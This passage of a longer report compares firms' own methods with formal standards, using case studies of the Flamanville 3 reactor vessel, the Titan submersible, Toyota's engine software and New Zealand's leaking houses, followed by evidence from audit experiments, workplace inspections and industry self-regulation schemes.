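The plant stays within the limit with either exception alone, but with both it exceeds the limit about sixfold. The firm could honestly justify the shared sensor by pointing to the reliable valve, and the yearly test by pointing to the two independent protections ahead of the valve. Each justification relies on a protection that the other exception weakens.

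The FAA requires that designers use certain simplified load calculations together, which guards against a similar problem, and the NRC, in its draft guidance, asks applicants to consider the combined effect of their substitutions. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten exceptions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. It is quicker to list the protections that each exception's justification relies on, then check whether any other exception weakens one of them.

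## Four cases in which a firm's own method replaced the standard

At the Flamanville 3 reactor in France, the nuclear regulator supervised the testing of a substitute for the standard before anyone relied on it. The companies behind the Titan submersible, Toyota's engine software and New Zealand's leaking houses faced weaker checks or none. Outsiders learned much of what they know about these companies' methods only after a fatal accident, a lawsuit or widespread rot.

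These cases can't show how often substitutes fail, because they became known when something went wrong, and a firm whose own method works doesn't attract an inquiry. They also can't show what following the standard would have achieved, because there was no comparison, such as a second Titan built to the usual rules and dived alongside the first. But investigators obtained test records, source code and internal complaints that firms rarely publish.

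### The Flamanville 3 reactor vessel

Flamanville 3 is an EPR-design reactor owned by the French utility EDF. The manufacturer, Areva NP, forged the top and bottom domes of the reactor's pressure vessel in 2006 and 2007. The top dome forms the closure head, a removable lid.

French rules required the steel in these domes to be tough and consistent. The industry's construction code, RCC-M, allowed at most 0.22 per cent carbon in the finished part, because extra carbon makes steel stronger but less able to stop a crack from spreading. A government order on nuclear pressure equipment gave 60 joules as the energy a small specimen should absorb when a blow breaks it at 0°C. The order separately required "technical qualification", in which the manufacturer shows it has identified and controlled the risk of uneven steel.

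The domes failed on all three points. The top of a large ingot solidifies last and ends up with more carbon. Areva NP cut about a fifth off the top of each ingot, but this left some of the carbon-rich steel in the middle of the dome. The carbon content reached 0.32 per cent in places, according to the *Note on the assessment of the serviceability of the closure head* (2017) by IRSN, the public institute that advised the French Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN). Areva NP found the problem in late 2014 when it tested a similar dome made for an American project. Six specimens absorbed an average of 52 joules, and the weakest absorbed only 36.

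Areva NP needed two kinds of permission to use the domes. The order lets a manufacturer that misses the 60-joule value show "by other means" that its steel is ductile and tough enough. ASN (2017) described the company's test programme as meant to do this and to demonstrate "an overall equivalent level of safety". But new tests could not undo the failure of technical qualification. ASN found that the company had not taken sufficient account of existing techniques for removing the carbon-rich zone. The company needed an exemption for that failure, and ASN could grant one in a case of "particular difficulty" if the applicant showed that it had adequately prevented or limited the risks.

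Replacing the parts would have been difficult. ASN and IRSN's *Analysis of the consequences of the anomaly in the Flamanville EPR reactor* (2017) gives the companies' estimates of at least 75 months for a new closure head and 86 months for a new bottom. To replace the bottom, workers would have had to lift the vessel out of its pit and rebuild some of the surrounding structure.

The company's argument rested on how a vessel breaks. A sudden fracture needs a harmful flaw, steel that isn't tough enough and a large load, all in the same place. Areva NP therefore assumed that the domes contained a crack just big enough for its inspections to detect. It calculated the stress on that crack in normal operation and in accidents, such as a rush of cold water against hot steel, and compared the result with the toughness it had measured. ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017)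 expresses the comparison as a reserve factor:

reserve factor = toughness ÷ (safety factor × stress)

If a factor is greater than 1, the crack should not start to grow. The extra carbon reduced the factors significantly, but they all stayed above 1.

Engineers can't measure toughness without destroying the steel, so Areva NP cut up three similar domes, one made for the Hinkley Point project in Britain and two for the American project. Areva's *Flamanville 3 EPR* (2017) reports a total of more than 1,700 samples. The company first planned to test two domes, down to the middle of the steel. Early results in 2016 led it to add the third dome and to take samples from deeper in the two American ones.

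The results would have meant little unless the sacrificed domes were similar to those at Flamanville, so Areva NP compared the weight and chemistry of the ingots, the forging, the amount of metal removed and the rate of cooling. It found that its workers had pressed the middle of the Flamanville closure head thinner during forging. A simulation suggested that this had widened the carbon-rich zone from about 93 to 104 centimetres, which the company considered a slight difference.

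ASN reviewed Areva NP's method in 2015, before most of the tests, and accepted it in principle with additional demands. This had some of the benefit of fixing a margin in advance, because Areva NP could not design its argument around the results and had to go back to ASN when early results made it change the plan. ASN also appointed the inspection company Bureau Veritas to monitor the work. For most kinds of test, its inspectors watched every one, and they spent an estimated 2,278 person-days in total, about ten years of work for one person. Areva NP and its subcontractors reported 62 deviations from procedure. Bureau Veritas raised another 30 observations and three formal non-conformities, and closed all of them.

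Two of the three laboratories that did the main mechanical tests were independent of Areva. The third belonged to Areva and did all the tests of how the steel tears at high temperature, because the other two couldn't test at 330°C. ASN inspected that laboratory without warning. IRSN repeated parts of the fracture analysis with its own calculations and found no reason to question Areva's results.

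Areva NP claimed that both domes were fit for service and needed no special inspections during operation. IRSN accepted that they were strong enough, but not that this made them as good as properly made domes. The safety case for such a reactor assumes that the vessel can't break, so the plant has no system designed to cope if it does. That assumption depends on good manufacture as well as adequate strength. A later calculation could not restore the missing assurance about manufacture, so IRSN wanted regular inspections to compensate.

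ASN agreed in its opinion of October 2017, but set conditions. EDF had to inspect the bottom dome periodically for cracks in the first 20 millimetres beneath each surface. Nobody had shown that similar inspections were possible on the closure head, which has many openings for control rods and instruments, so ASN said EDF could not use that head after 2024. EDF also had to find out how the unusual steel would age. It planned to heat samples to 375°C for about four and a half years to imitate 60 years of operation. Reviewers worried that the higher temperature might change the steel differently, so EDF agreed to keep 18 more samples at 350°C for about 17 years.

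In *Commentaire sur le projet de décision de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2018), Laponche objected to the authorisation and accused Areva and EDF of a decade of technical faults and concealment. ASN was also under commercial pressure, whether or not this affected its judgement. *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1021* (2017) allowed French state aid to Areva on condition that ASN did not find the parts unfit because of the carbon, or that EDF took a decision that would serve instead. Areva's forge at Le Creusot, which had made the domes, had a history of irregularities, and ASN made the company repeat some of the original manufacturing tests. The best evidence of ASN's independence is that it refused the company's main request, to use both domes without extra inspections.

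ASN authorised the vessel in October 2018. Construction then ran late, and the manufacturer, by then called Framatome, asked to keep the closure head until the first refuelling outage. ASN (2023) agreed, because the head would still be in use for less time than ASN had expected in 2018. The reactor reached full power in December 2025. ASN's successor, ASNR, approved the replacement in *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-025339* (2026), and Boursorama's *Nucléaire* reported that EDF would fit the new head during a 350-day shutdown starting on 26 September 2026.

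The vessel's safe operation so far is only weak evidence that ASN was right, because vessel failures are so rare that even a much weaker dome would probably have survived two years. According to the official record, the domes broke the rules, the tests found enough toughness but with reduced margins, and the regulator accepted one dome for the long term and the other only temporarily. EDF also had to pay for a second closure head, so the substitute was not cheap.

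### The submersible Titan

Owners of deep-diving submersibles usually have them "classed", which means that a classification society, such as DNV or the American Bureau of Shipping, reviews the design against its rules, watches the construction and tests, and keeps inspecting the vessel in service. ASME publishes a consensus standard for pressure vessels that hold people. No law required OceanGate, an American company that sold trips to the wreck of the Titanic, to have its submersible classed for dives in international waters.

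OceanGate built Titan with a carbon-fibre cylinder between titanium ends. Most deep submersibles have a metal sphere, which spreads pressure evenly and behaves in ways engineers understand well. Carbon fibre is lighter and let OceanGate carry five people, but its layers can separate under repeated loading, and the damage is hard to see. Instead of classification, OceanGate relied on its own analysis and test dives, and on a monitoring system of microphones and strain gauges on the hull that was supposed to warn the pilot of damage in time to return to the surface.

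OceanGate's early marketing claimed that Titan's design would meet or exceed the safety standards of DNV GL, as DNV was then called. In March 2018 the Marine Technology Society's committee on crewed submersibles drafted a letter to Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive, and more than three dozen people from the industry signed it. The signatories objected that the claim misled the public, because OceanGate did not appear to intend to follow DNV GL's rules. They warned that the company's experimental approach could have catastrophic results. They did not ask it to give up carbon fibre, but urged it to run a test programme that DNV GL or a similar body would review and witness.

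Rush read the letter but did not take this advice. In 2019 OceanGate published a blog post explaining why Titan wasn't classed. It gave two main reasons:

- Operators' mistakes cause most accidents at sea and in the air, and classing a vessel does nothing about those.
- Outside experts would need years to understand a new design, which would slow innovation.

The second reason has some merit, since consensus standards lag behind technology and the existing rules had no established process for approving a hull like Titan's. The first reason rests on a statistical mistake. Mechanical failures are rare among vessels that have passed outside inspection, but that may be partly because of the inspection, so their record is not evidence that a vessel that skipped it is safe.

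Nobody outside OceanGate had the job of approving the hull. David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a report in January 2018 listing safety problems, and the company dismissed him soon afterwards. He complained to OSHA, which passed the information to the Coast Guard, but no agency stopped the project. Cruising World's *Coast Guard* described gaps in the rules for novel submersibles, including insufficient documentation requirements and inconsistent use of the label "oceanographic research vessel". OceanGate also called its paying passengers "mission specialists", a term that suggested they were crew.

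Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck, killing Rush and the other four people aboard. It was the submersible's 88th dive. *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (2025), by the safety engineer Ladkin, reports that dive 80, in 2022, ended with very loud noises and other clear signs that layers of the hull were separating. The monitoring system recorded the event, but the company misread the data and went on diving.

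The earlier dives could not have shown that the hull was safe. Even if Titan had made 87 identical dives without an implosion, the rule of three would show only that the risk was probably below 3.4 per cent per dive. The real evidence was weaker because OceanGate had replaced a cracked hull partway through the series and many dives were much shallower than the Titanic wreck. The rule also assumes a constant risk, but each deep dive could weaken the hull for the next.

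Two official inquiries reported in 2025. A Coast Guard board published its findings in August, with 17 safety recommendations (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). It concluded that the deaths were preventable. According to PortNews's summary, the main contributing factors were OceanGate's inadequate processes for design, certification, maintenance and inspection, in a workplace that suppressed safety concerns. The company had also stored Titan outside in conditions that probably weakened it further. Deliso reported that Rush had received repeated warnings about the danger (*Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, 2025).

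In October, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed an "inadequate engineering process" that had failed to establish how strong and durable the hull was. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025) noted that the hull was probably weaker than it needed to be and that the company's testing was insufficient. According to gCaptain, the NTSB also found that voluntary guidance and the regulations for small passenger vessels were not tailored closely enough to such submersibles to ensure that the vessels met established technical standards.

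These findings don't prove that a classed Titan would have survived. A classification society might have refused to class a carbon-fibre hull, in which case OceanGate would have had to build a different submersible or abandon the business. But an outside reviewer would have asked how strong the hull was, and the NTSB found that OceanGate did not know. The monitoring system also needed its own validation. A warning can substitute for a strong hull only if it comes early enough and the operator understands it, and OceanGate had tested neither assumption adequately.

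### Toyota's engine-control software

In many cars the accelerator pedal is connected to the engine only through a computer, which reads the pedal's position and controls the air, fuel and spark. After a fatal crash in 2009 and a series of recalls, Congress and regulators asked whether faults in Toyota's electronics could make its cars accelerate by themselves.

The relevant standard was MISRA C, a set of guidelines from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association for writing safer programs in the C language. C allows many risky operations, such as writing a value into the wrong part of memory, and MISRA C restricts or bans them. The 1998 edition, which applied when Toyota's programmers wrote the code, had 93 required rules and 34 advisory ones. A company could depart from a rule if it recorded the departure and the reason. The association was an industry group, not a formal standards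 body, and no American regulation required carmakers to follow its guidelines.

Toyota used its own coding standard, which contained only 11 of the 127 MISRA C rules, according to *Toyota's killer firmware*, an account of the expert evidence in a later lawsuit. Hackaday's *Toyota's Code Didn't Meet Standards and Might Have Led to Death* (2016) reported that Toyota blamed drivers for the incidents and said its software met its internal standards. The company did not have to show that its standard was as good as MISRA C, and its defence did not depend on that.

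Two groups of outsiders examined the code. The first was a team from NASA, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for help in 2010. It published its findings as NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), with a separate 134-page appendix on software. The second was a group led by Michael Barr, a software engineer who worked for plaintiffs suing Toyota and studied the source code in a secure room. Their counts appear in Mecrisp-Stellaris Folkdoc's *Critical Systems*, a reposted account of the case, and in *Toyota's killer firmware*:

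| Rules applied to the code | Result |
|---|---|
| The 11 MISRA C rules in Toyota's own standard | The code broke five of them |
| 35 MISRA C rules, checked by NASA on the parts of the code it had | 7,134 violations |
| The 2004 edition of MISRA C, checked by Barr | 81,514 violations |

The top row is the most damaging to Toyota's defence because it measures the company against rules it had chosen. The other two are harder to interpret because NASA used fewer rules and saw less of the code, while Barr used an edition published after Toyota had written much of the code. Barr cited a rule of thumb that every 30 violations come with about three minor bugs and one major one. This would imply about 240 major bugs from NASA's count and 2,700 from Barr's, so the estimate depends heavily on which rules the checker picks. Many violations are also harmless.

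Barr's other findings don't depend on counting violations. The software had about 11,000 global variables, which many parts of a program can change, so a fault in one place can cause trouble somewhere unrelated. He rated 67 functions too complex to test properly. Toyota's reviews of its own code were inadequate, and it had no system for tracking bugs. The company would have struggled to show that its process caught the same errors as MISRA C, because it hadn't kept the necessary records.

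An Oklahoma jury considered the question in *Bookout v. Toyota* in October 2013. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped out of control as she left a highway in 2007. She was seriously injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Barr testified that corruption in the computer's memory could stop one software task, leaving the throttle open and disabling several safeguards meant to catch such a fault. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had shown the fault happening in her car. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

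NASA had reached a different result two years earlier. Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software* quotes the team's leader, Michael Kirsch, as saying that it "found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". NHTSA attributed the incidents it could explain to sticking pedals, floor mats that trapped the pedal and drivers who pressed the accelerator by mistake. The National Academies later reviewed NHTSA's work and reported that the agency had also examined its whole complaint database, along with warranty records and crash investigations.

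The two conclusions are less contradictory than they look. NASA looked for proof that the electronics had caused the reported accelerations and found none, but said this did not rule out such a fault. The jury had to decide only what was more likely than not in one crash. Barr had more time with the code than NASA, and said that NASA had wrongly believed the main chip had error-correcting memory. But he could show only that the fault he described was possible, since it would leave no trace in the car. Because Toyota settled, no appeal court examined his theory. The jury also did not state in its verdict which defect it believed in.

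People also disagree about the official investigation. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consulting firm that has worked with plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the agencies reached their conclusions. Toyota's source code was a trade secret, so other engineers couldn't settle the argument by reading it.

Nobody has shown that following MISRA C would have prevented the Bookout crash. Its rules govern how programmers write individual pieces of code, whereas Barr's main theory concerned how Toyota had arranged its tasks and safeguards. A company could follow every rule and still put a safeguard inside the task it was supposed to monitor. The evidence is firmer about Toyota's in-house standard, which included only 11 MISRA C rules. A gap analysis would have shown that the other 116 had no counterpart, and Toyota would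 have had to say what it did instead for each.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed instructions with a performance-based code. The building industry had complained about heavy-handed regulation since at least the late 1970s, according to Regulatory Toolkit's *Regulating the Building Industry*. Under the new code, walls had to keep out water that could damage the building, and most cladding had to last at least 15 years. A builder could follow an "acceptable solution", a published design that officials had to accept, or propose an alternative.

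Many builders in the 1990s chose a smooth, plaster-like cladding that suited the fashionable Mediterranean style. They fixed it directly to the timber frame, often on houses with no eaves to keep rain off the walls. Traditional weatherboards leak a little too, but air can usually get behind them and dry the wood. The new walls depended on paint and sealant to keep out all the water, and any that got in through a cracked joint or leaking window stayed inside the wall.

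Manufacturers claimed that their cladding systems would meet the code if builders followed the instructions. The Building Industry Authority, the national regulator, could accredit a product, which obliged local councils to accept it. Without accreditation, a council could approve the cladding as an alternative if it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the building would comply. Councils often relied on the manufacturer's literature or a testing organisation's appraisal, and on other councils' earlier approvals of the same product. Owners could also use private certifiers, who competed for their business.

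These checks focused on individual products, but houses leaked where products met. A sheet of cladding might pass every laboratory test and still let in water around a badly fitted window. Keeping water out depended on the designer and the builder, and MBIE's *Weathertight homes*, a government case study, lists the end of the industry's apprenticeship scheme among the causes of the crisis. A manufacturer's claim that a wall would stay dry if properly installed was of limited use when many installers didn't know how to do it. Crosbie (2021), in *Are leaky buildings behind us?*, wrote that the industry did not properly understand how these systems performed.

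Rot can take years to show, so builders had put up thousands of these houses before the pattern became clear. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that put the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion. The firm also estimated that the problem probably affected about 42,000 homes, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000. Relying on results hidden inside a wall creates this kind of uncertainty, because owners often couldn't tell whether their house was rotting without cutting holes in it.

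The Building Industry Authority appointed a group to investigate in February 2002, and the group's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) followed that August. In an addendum two months later, Hunn and colleagues criticised the Act, the regulations and the way officials had applied them, each to some degree. As the NZ Herald reported, they found that the Act put too little emphasis on weathertight and durable homes and that the process for accrediting building products was inadequate. But they did not want to return to highly prescriptive rules. They saw "ample evidence" that the Act had brought real benefits by giving people more freedom to innovate and to choose designs and materials.

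Zuccollo and Hensen questioned whether performance-based law had caused the crisis at all. Two comparisons support their doubts. Britain, Japan and Australia moved towards performance-based building rules at around the same time but did not become known for leaking houses on this scale. In the same period, thousands of apartments in and around Vancouver leaked and rotted under a more prescriptive Canadian code. New Zealand's climate, fashions and shortage of trained builders may have mattered as much as the form of its law.

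A consensus standard also contributed to the damage. Builders had long treated framing timber with preservatives, but in the 1990s New Zealand's timber standard, NZS 3602, began to allow untreated, kiln-dried pine in outside walls. Untreated pine lasts well if it stays dry, and the standard was based on the assumption that it would. Cladding without a drainage gap is less dangerous if the frame behind it can tolerate some damp. Either change might have been tolerable alone, but together they removed both protections, like the two exceptions in the chemical plant example, so a house could rot even if its builder followed the timber standard exactly.

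The government corrected both parts. According to the International Code Council's *Lessons Learned*, a 2003 revision of NZS 3602 stopped allowing untreated timber in exterior walls, and Parliament passed a new Building Act in 2004. Officials also rewrote the acceptable solution for keeping out moisture. It now scores a house on features such as height, wind exposure and eaves width, and requires a drained cavity behind many claddings when the risk is higher. Because the rewritten solution covered the new kinds of wall, councils no longer had to judge each one as an alternative.

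Much of the cost had already fallen on people who had not chosen the cladding. Many building companies had closed by the time owners sued, which left councils as the defendants most able to pay. The government later offered to pay a quarter of agreed repair costs if the council paid another quarter, with the owner covering the rest. The Supreme Court then held that councils owed the same kind of duty to owners of commercial buildings. Hesketh Henry's *Leaking buildings a council class action in the making* describes a further wave of claims over repairs that have failed despite supposedly complying with the 2004 Act and the code.

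## Experiments and field data on self-declared and independently checked compliance

Researchers have studied larger groups of firms, sometimes with random assignment, to learn how often firms overstate their compliance and whether outside checks change their behavior. Most of this work concerns pollution, injuries and other harms that are common enough to measure.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

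The strongest experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Companies certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems, also choose and pay their auditors, as do AI developers that hire their own.

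The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants could still buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. Proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

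Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, moved 233 of them at random to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
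- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

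Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the engineers put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

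"Just under" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. Under the old system, the engineers found that only 56 per cent of readings met the limits, but auditors had reported that about 85 per cent did, so roughly a third of the reported passes were false. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

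About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimated effect depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts it by nearly half.

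The researchers made the changes as a package, so they can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. The regulator was also unusually willing to punish violations. It had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. More honest audits might have changed little if nobody had punished violations.

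In a parallel experiment, the same researchers arranged more government inspections for a random group of plants and found little effect on average pollution. Officials were already concentrating on the plants they suspected, so many of the extra visits went to less serious polluters.

An auditor in Gujarat compares a measurement with a published limit, and a second measurement can show that the first was false. An assessor has more room for opinion when judging whether a firm's own method is equivalent to a standard. If a second assessor disagrees, the first may have been lenient or may have honestly weighed the evidence differently, so a regulator would find it harder to pay assessors a bonus for accuracy.

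### Workplace inspections

Government safety inspectors don't depend on firms for their fees, so studies of their visits show the effect that independent checks can have. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces randomly selected for state inspection with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt sales, employment or firms' survival.

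The word "randomized" in the study's title overstates the design. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* explains that the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the original draw, so they chose a comparison group by matching industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. The department rated the evidence as moderate.

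The same researchers later studied a true lottery, which the federal agency, OSHA, had used to choose which high-injury workplaces to inspect. Between 2001 and 2010, 13,251 workplaces entered it. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, in the analysis specified in advance, each inspection reduced injuries serious enough to cause time off work by about 4 per cent over four years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. If the estimate is right, it prevented 0.8 injuries on average, so each avoided injury cost about $4,250.

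The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reported a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years. Part of the difference may come from how the two analyses treated workplaces not selected in the lottery. OSHA inspected about a quarter of these within three years anyway, which makes inspections look less effective than they are, and the 4 per cent figure doesn't correct for this. But that figure comes from an analysis the researchers fixed beforehand, which gave them less freedom to choose their method. It is safer to say that inspections reduced serious injuries by somewhere between 4 and 9 per cent than to rely on the larger figure alone.

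Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, also found a benefit, using a different method. They compared workplaces whose earlier injury rates were just above and just below the cutoff that OSHA's programme used to target inspections. They estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 of the more serious cases per 100 full-time workers, with the clearest effect in manufacturing. This estimate applies mainly to workplaces near the cutoff.

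An inspection seems to help mostly at the workplace that gets it. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) found small declines in injuries at other workplaces in the same area and industry, none of them statistically significant. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). The article also gives the researchers' estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using predictions, instead of past injury rates, to choose which workplaces to inspect. A regulator deciding which substitutes to re-check has a similar problem, because a firm with a new method has little past record.

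### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry wrote its own code after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the code, called Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

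The code specified what members had to organise but set no results for them to achieve. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite a clause requiring "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could meet by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code. The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body had a stronger threat because it could pass its assessments to the NRC, and it had done so twice.

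King and Lenox used data on toxic releases to compare members with non-members. They found no evidence that members had improved faster, and some evidence that members had improved more slowly. Companies with poor records had a reason to join, because membership made them look like everyone else to outsiders. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself effectively without explicit sanctions.

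Large companies and heavy polluters were more likely to join, so members differed from non-members before joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants owned by member companies emitted about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

The industry had meanwhile changed the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. Members later had to get outside certification of their management systems too. In the trade press, Basta called the programme's move towards compulsory compliance and auditing "remarkable".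 In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King wrote that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had directly helped the programme.

It is less clear how much certification improved results. In a separate study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. Their data ran to 2010, so they covered several years with outside certification but also many without it. The programme may simply have worked better against accidents than against routine pollution. An explosion is expensive for the company and hard to hide, so managers have their own reasons to prevent one, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from steady chemical releases.

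### Certified management systems

Studies of ISO 14001 give mixed results. Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certification improved compliance with air pollution law. Blackman (2012) studied Mexican plants and found that certification brought no large or lasting improvement in compliance. Plants that the regulator had recently fined were more likely to get certified, perhaps to repair their reputations.

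Neither researcher could assign certificates at random, so both had to estimate what certified plants would have done without them. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified plants makes the standard look too good if careful plants tend to seek certificates, and too bad if plants in trouble do. The two countries also differed in how strictly officials enforced the law, which may explain part of the disagreement.

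Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance. Outsiders couldn't identify these facilities from the certificate alone.

Levine and Toffel, who had also studied the Californian inspections, looked at nearly 1,000 Californian companies that had adopted the quality standard ISO 9001. These companies grew faster than similar ones and were more likely to report no injuries, but their total injury costs did not fall detectably. The result for injury costs is unsurprising, because ISO 9001 is designed to help companies meet customers' requirements rather than protect workers.

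Newer evidence on a safety standard is more favourable. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Certified workplaces had fewer injuries even before certification, so a certificate could help a regulator identify safer workplaces even if the standard had no effect. The researchers estimated that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth.

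### When promises change conduct

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to study which companies improved after committing to police themselves in this way.

Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves if regulators often inspected them and their competitors. Companies were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they had never wanted to change. Those with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

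The firms that regulators most want to reform are the ones whose commitments are least reliable. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a detailed commitment from a firm with a good record and ask a firm without one for outside checks, even if both proposed the same method.

Companies also disclose selectively. The typical violation they reported under the agency's policy was minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Some researchers found that recently inspected facilities disclosed more, but a study of whole companies found no such effect.

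### Defence contractors' security scores

American defence contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information must usually meet 110 security requirements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Since late 2020, many have had to score themselves and enter the result in a government database. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on the requirement's importance, so the lowest possible score is −203. Government assessors check only some of these scores.

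Contractors who report their own scores are declaring conformity, not claiming equivalence. Some of these scores have been badly wrong, even though they should be among the easier declarations to get right because the government publishes both the requirements and the scoring method. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company didn't correct the reported score until June 2023, a few months after it received a government subpoena.

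MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from firms that knowingly make false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can start these cases and receive a share of any money recovered. The Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech's research corporation had reported a score of 98 for a computing environment that didn't correspond to any real system handling the protected information. The corporation settled for $875,000 in September 2025 without admitting liability. Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses paid $8.4 million that year over other alleged security failures.

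These cases show how large the gap can be, but not how common it is, because most began with an insider's complaint. To estimate the typical gap, the Pentagon would need to assess a random sample of contractors and publish their self-reported scores alongside the assessors' scores. The inspector general's 2019 review can't be used for this estimate because it did not sample contractors at random.

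The Pentagon has responded by relying less on self-assessment, as it did when it demanded outside confirmation from "equivalent" cloud services. Its certification programme began to appear in new contracts in November 2025. At first, most of these contracts require only a self-assessment, which a senior company official must affirm. The next phase, due in November 2026, requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Contractors will choose and pay their assessors, so the lesson from Gujarat about random re-checks applies here.

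### Medical devices and chains of comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows most medical devices that need its permission onto the market because it finds them "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called a predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference doesn't raise new kinds of safety questions. Many devices pass without a clinical trial. The maker chooses the predicate, which may itself have reached the market through comparison with a still earlier device.

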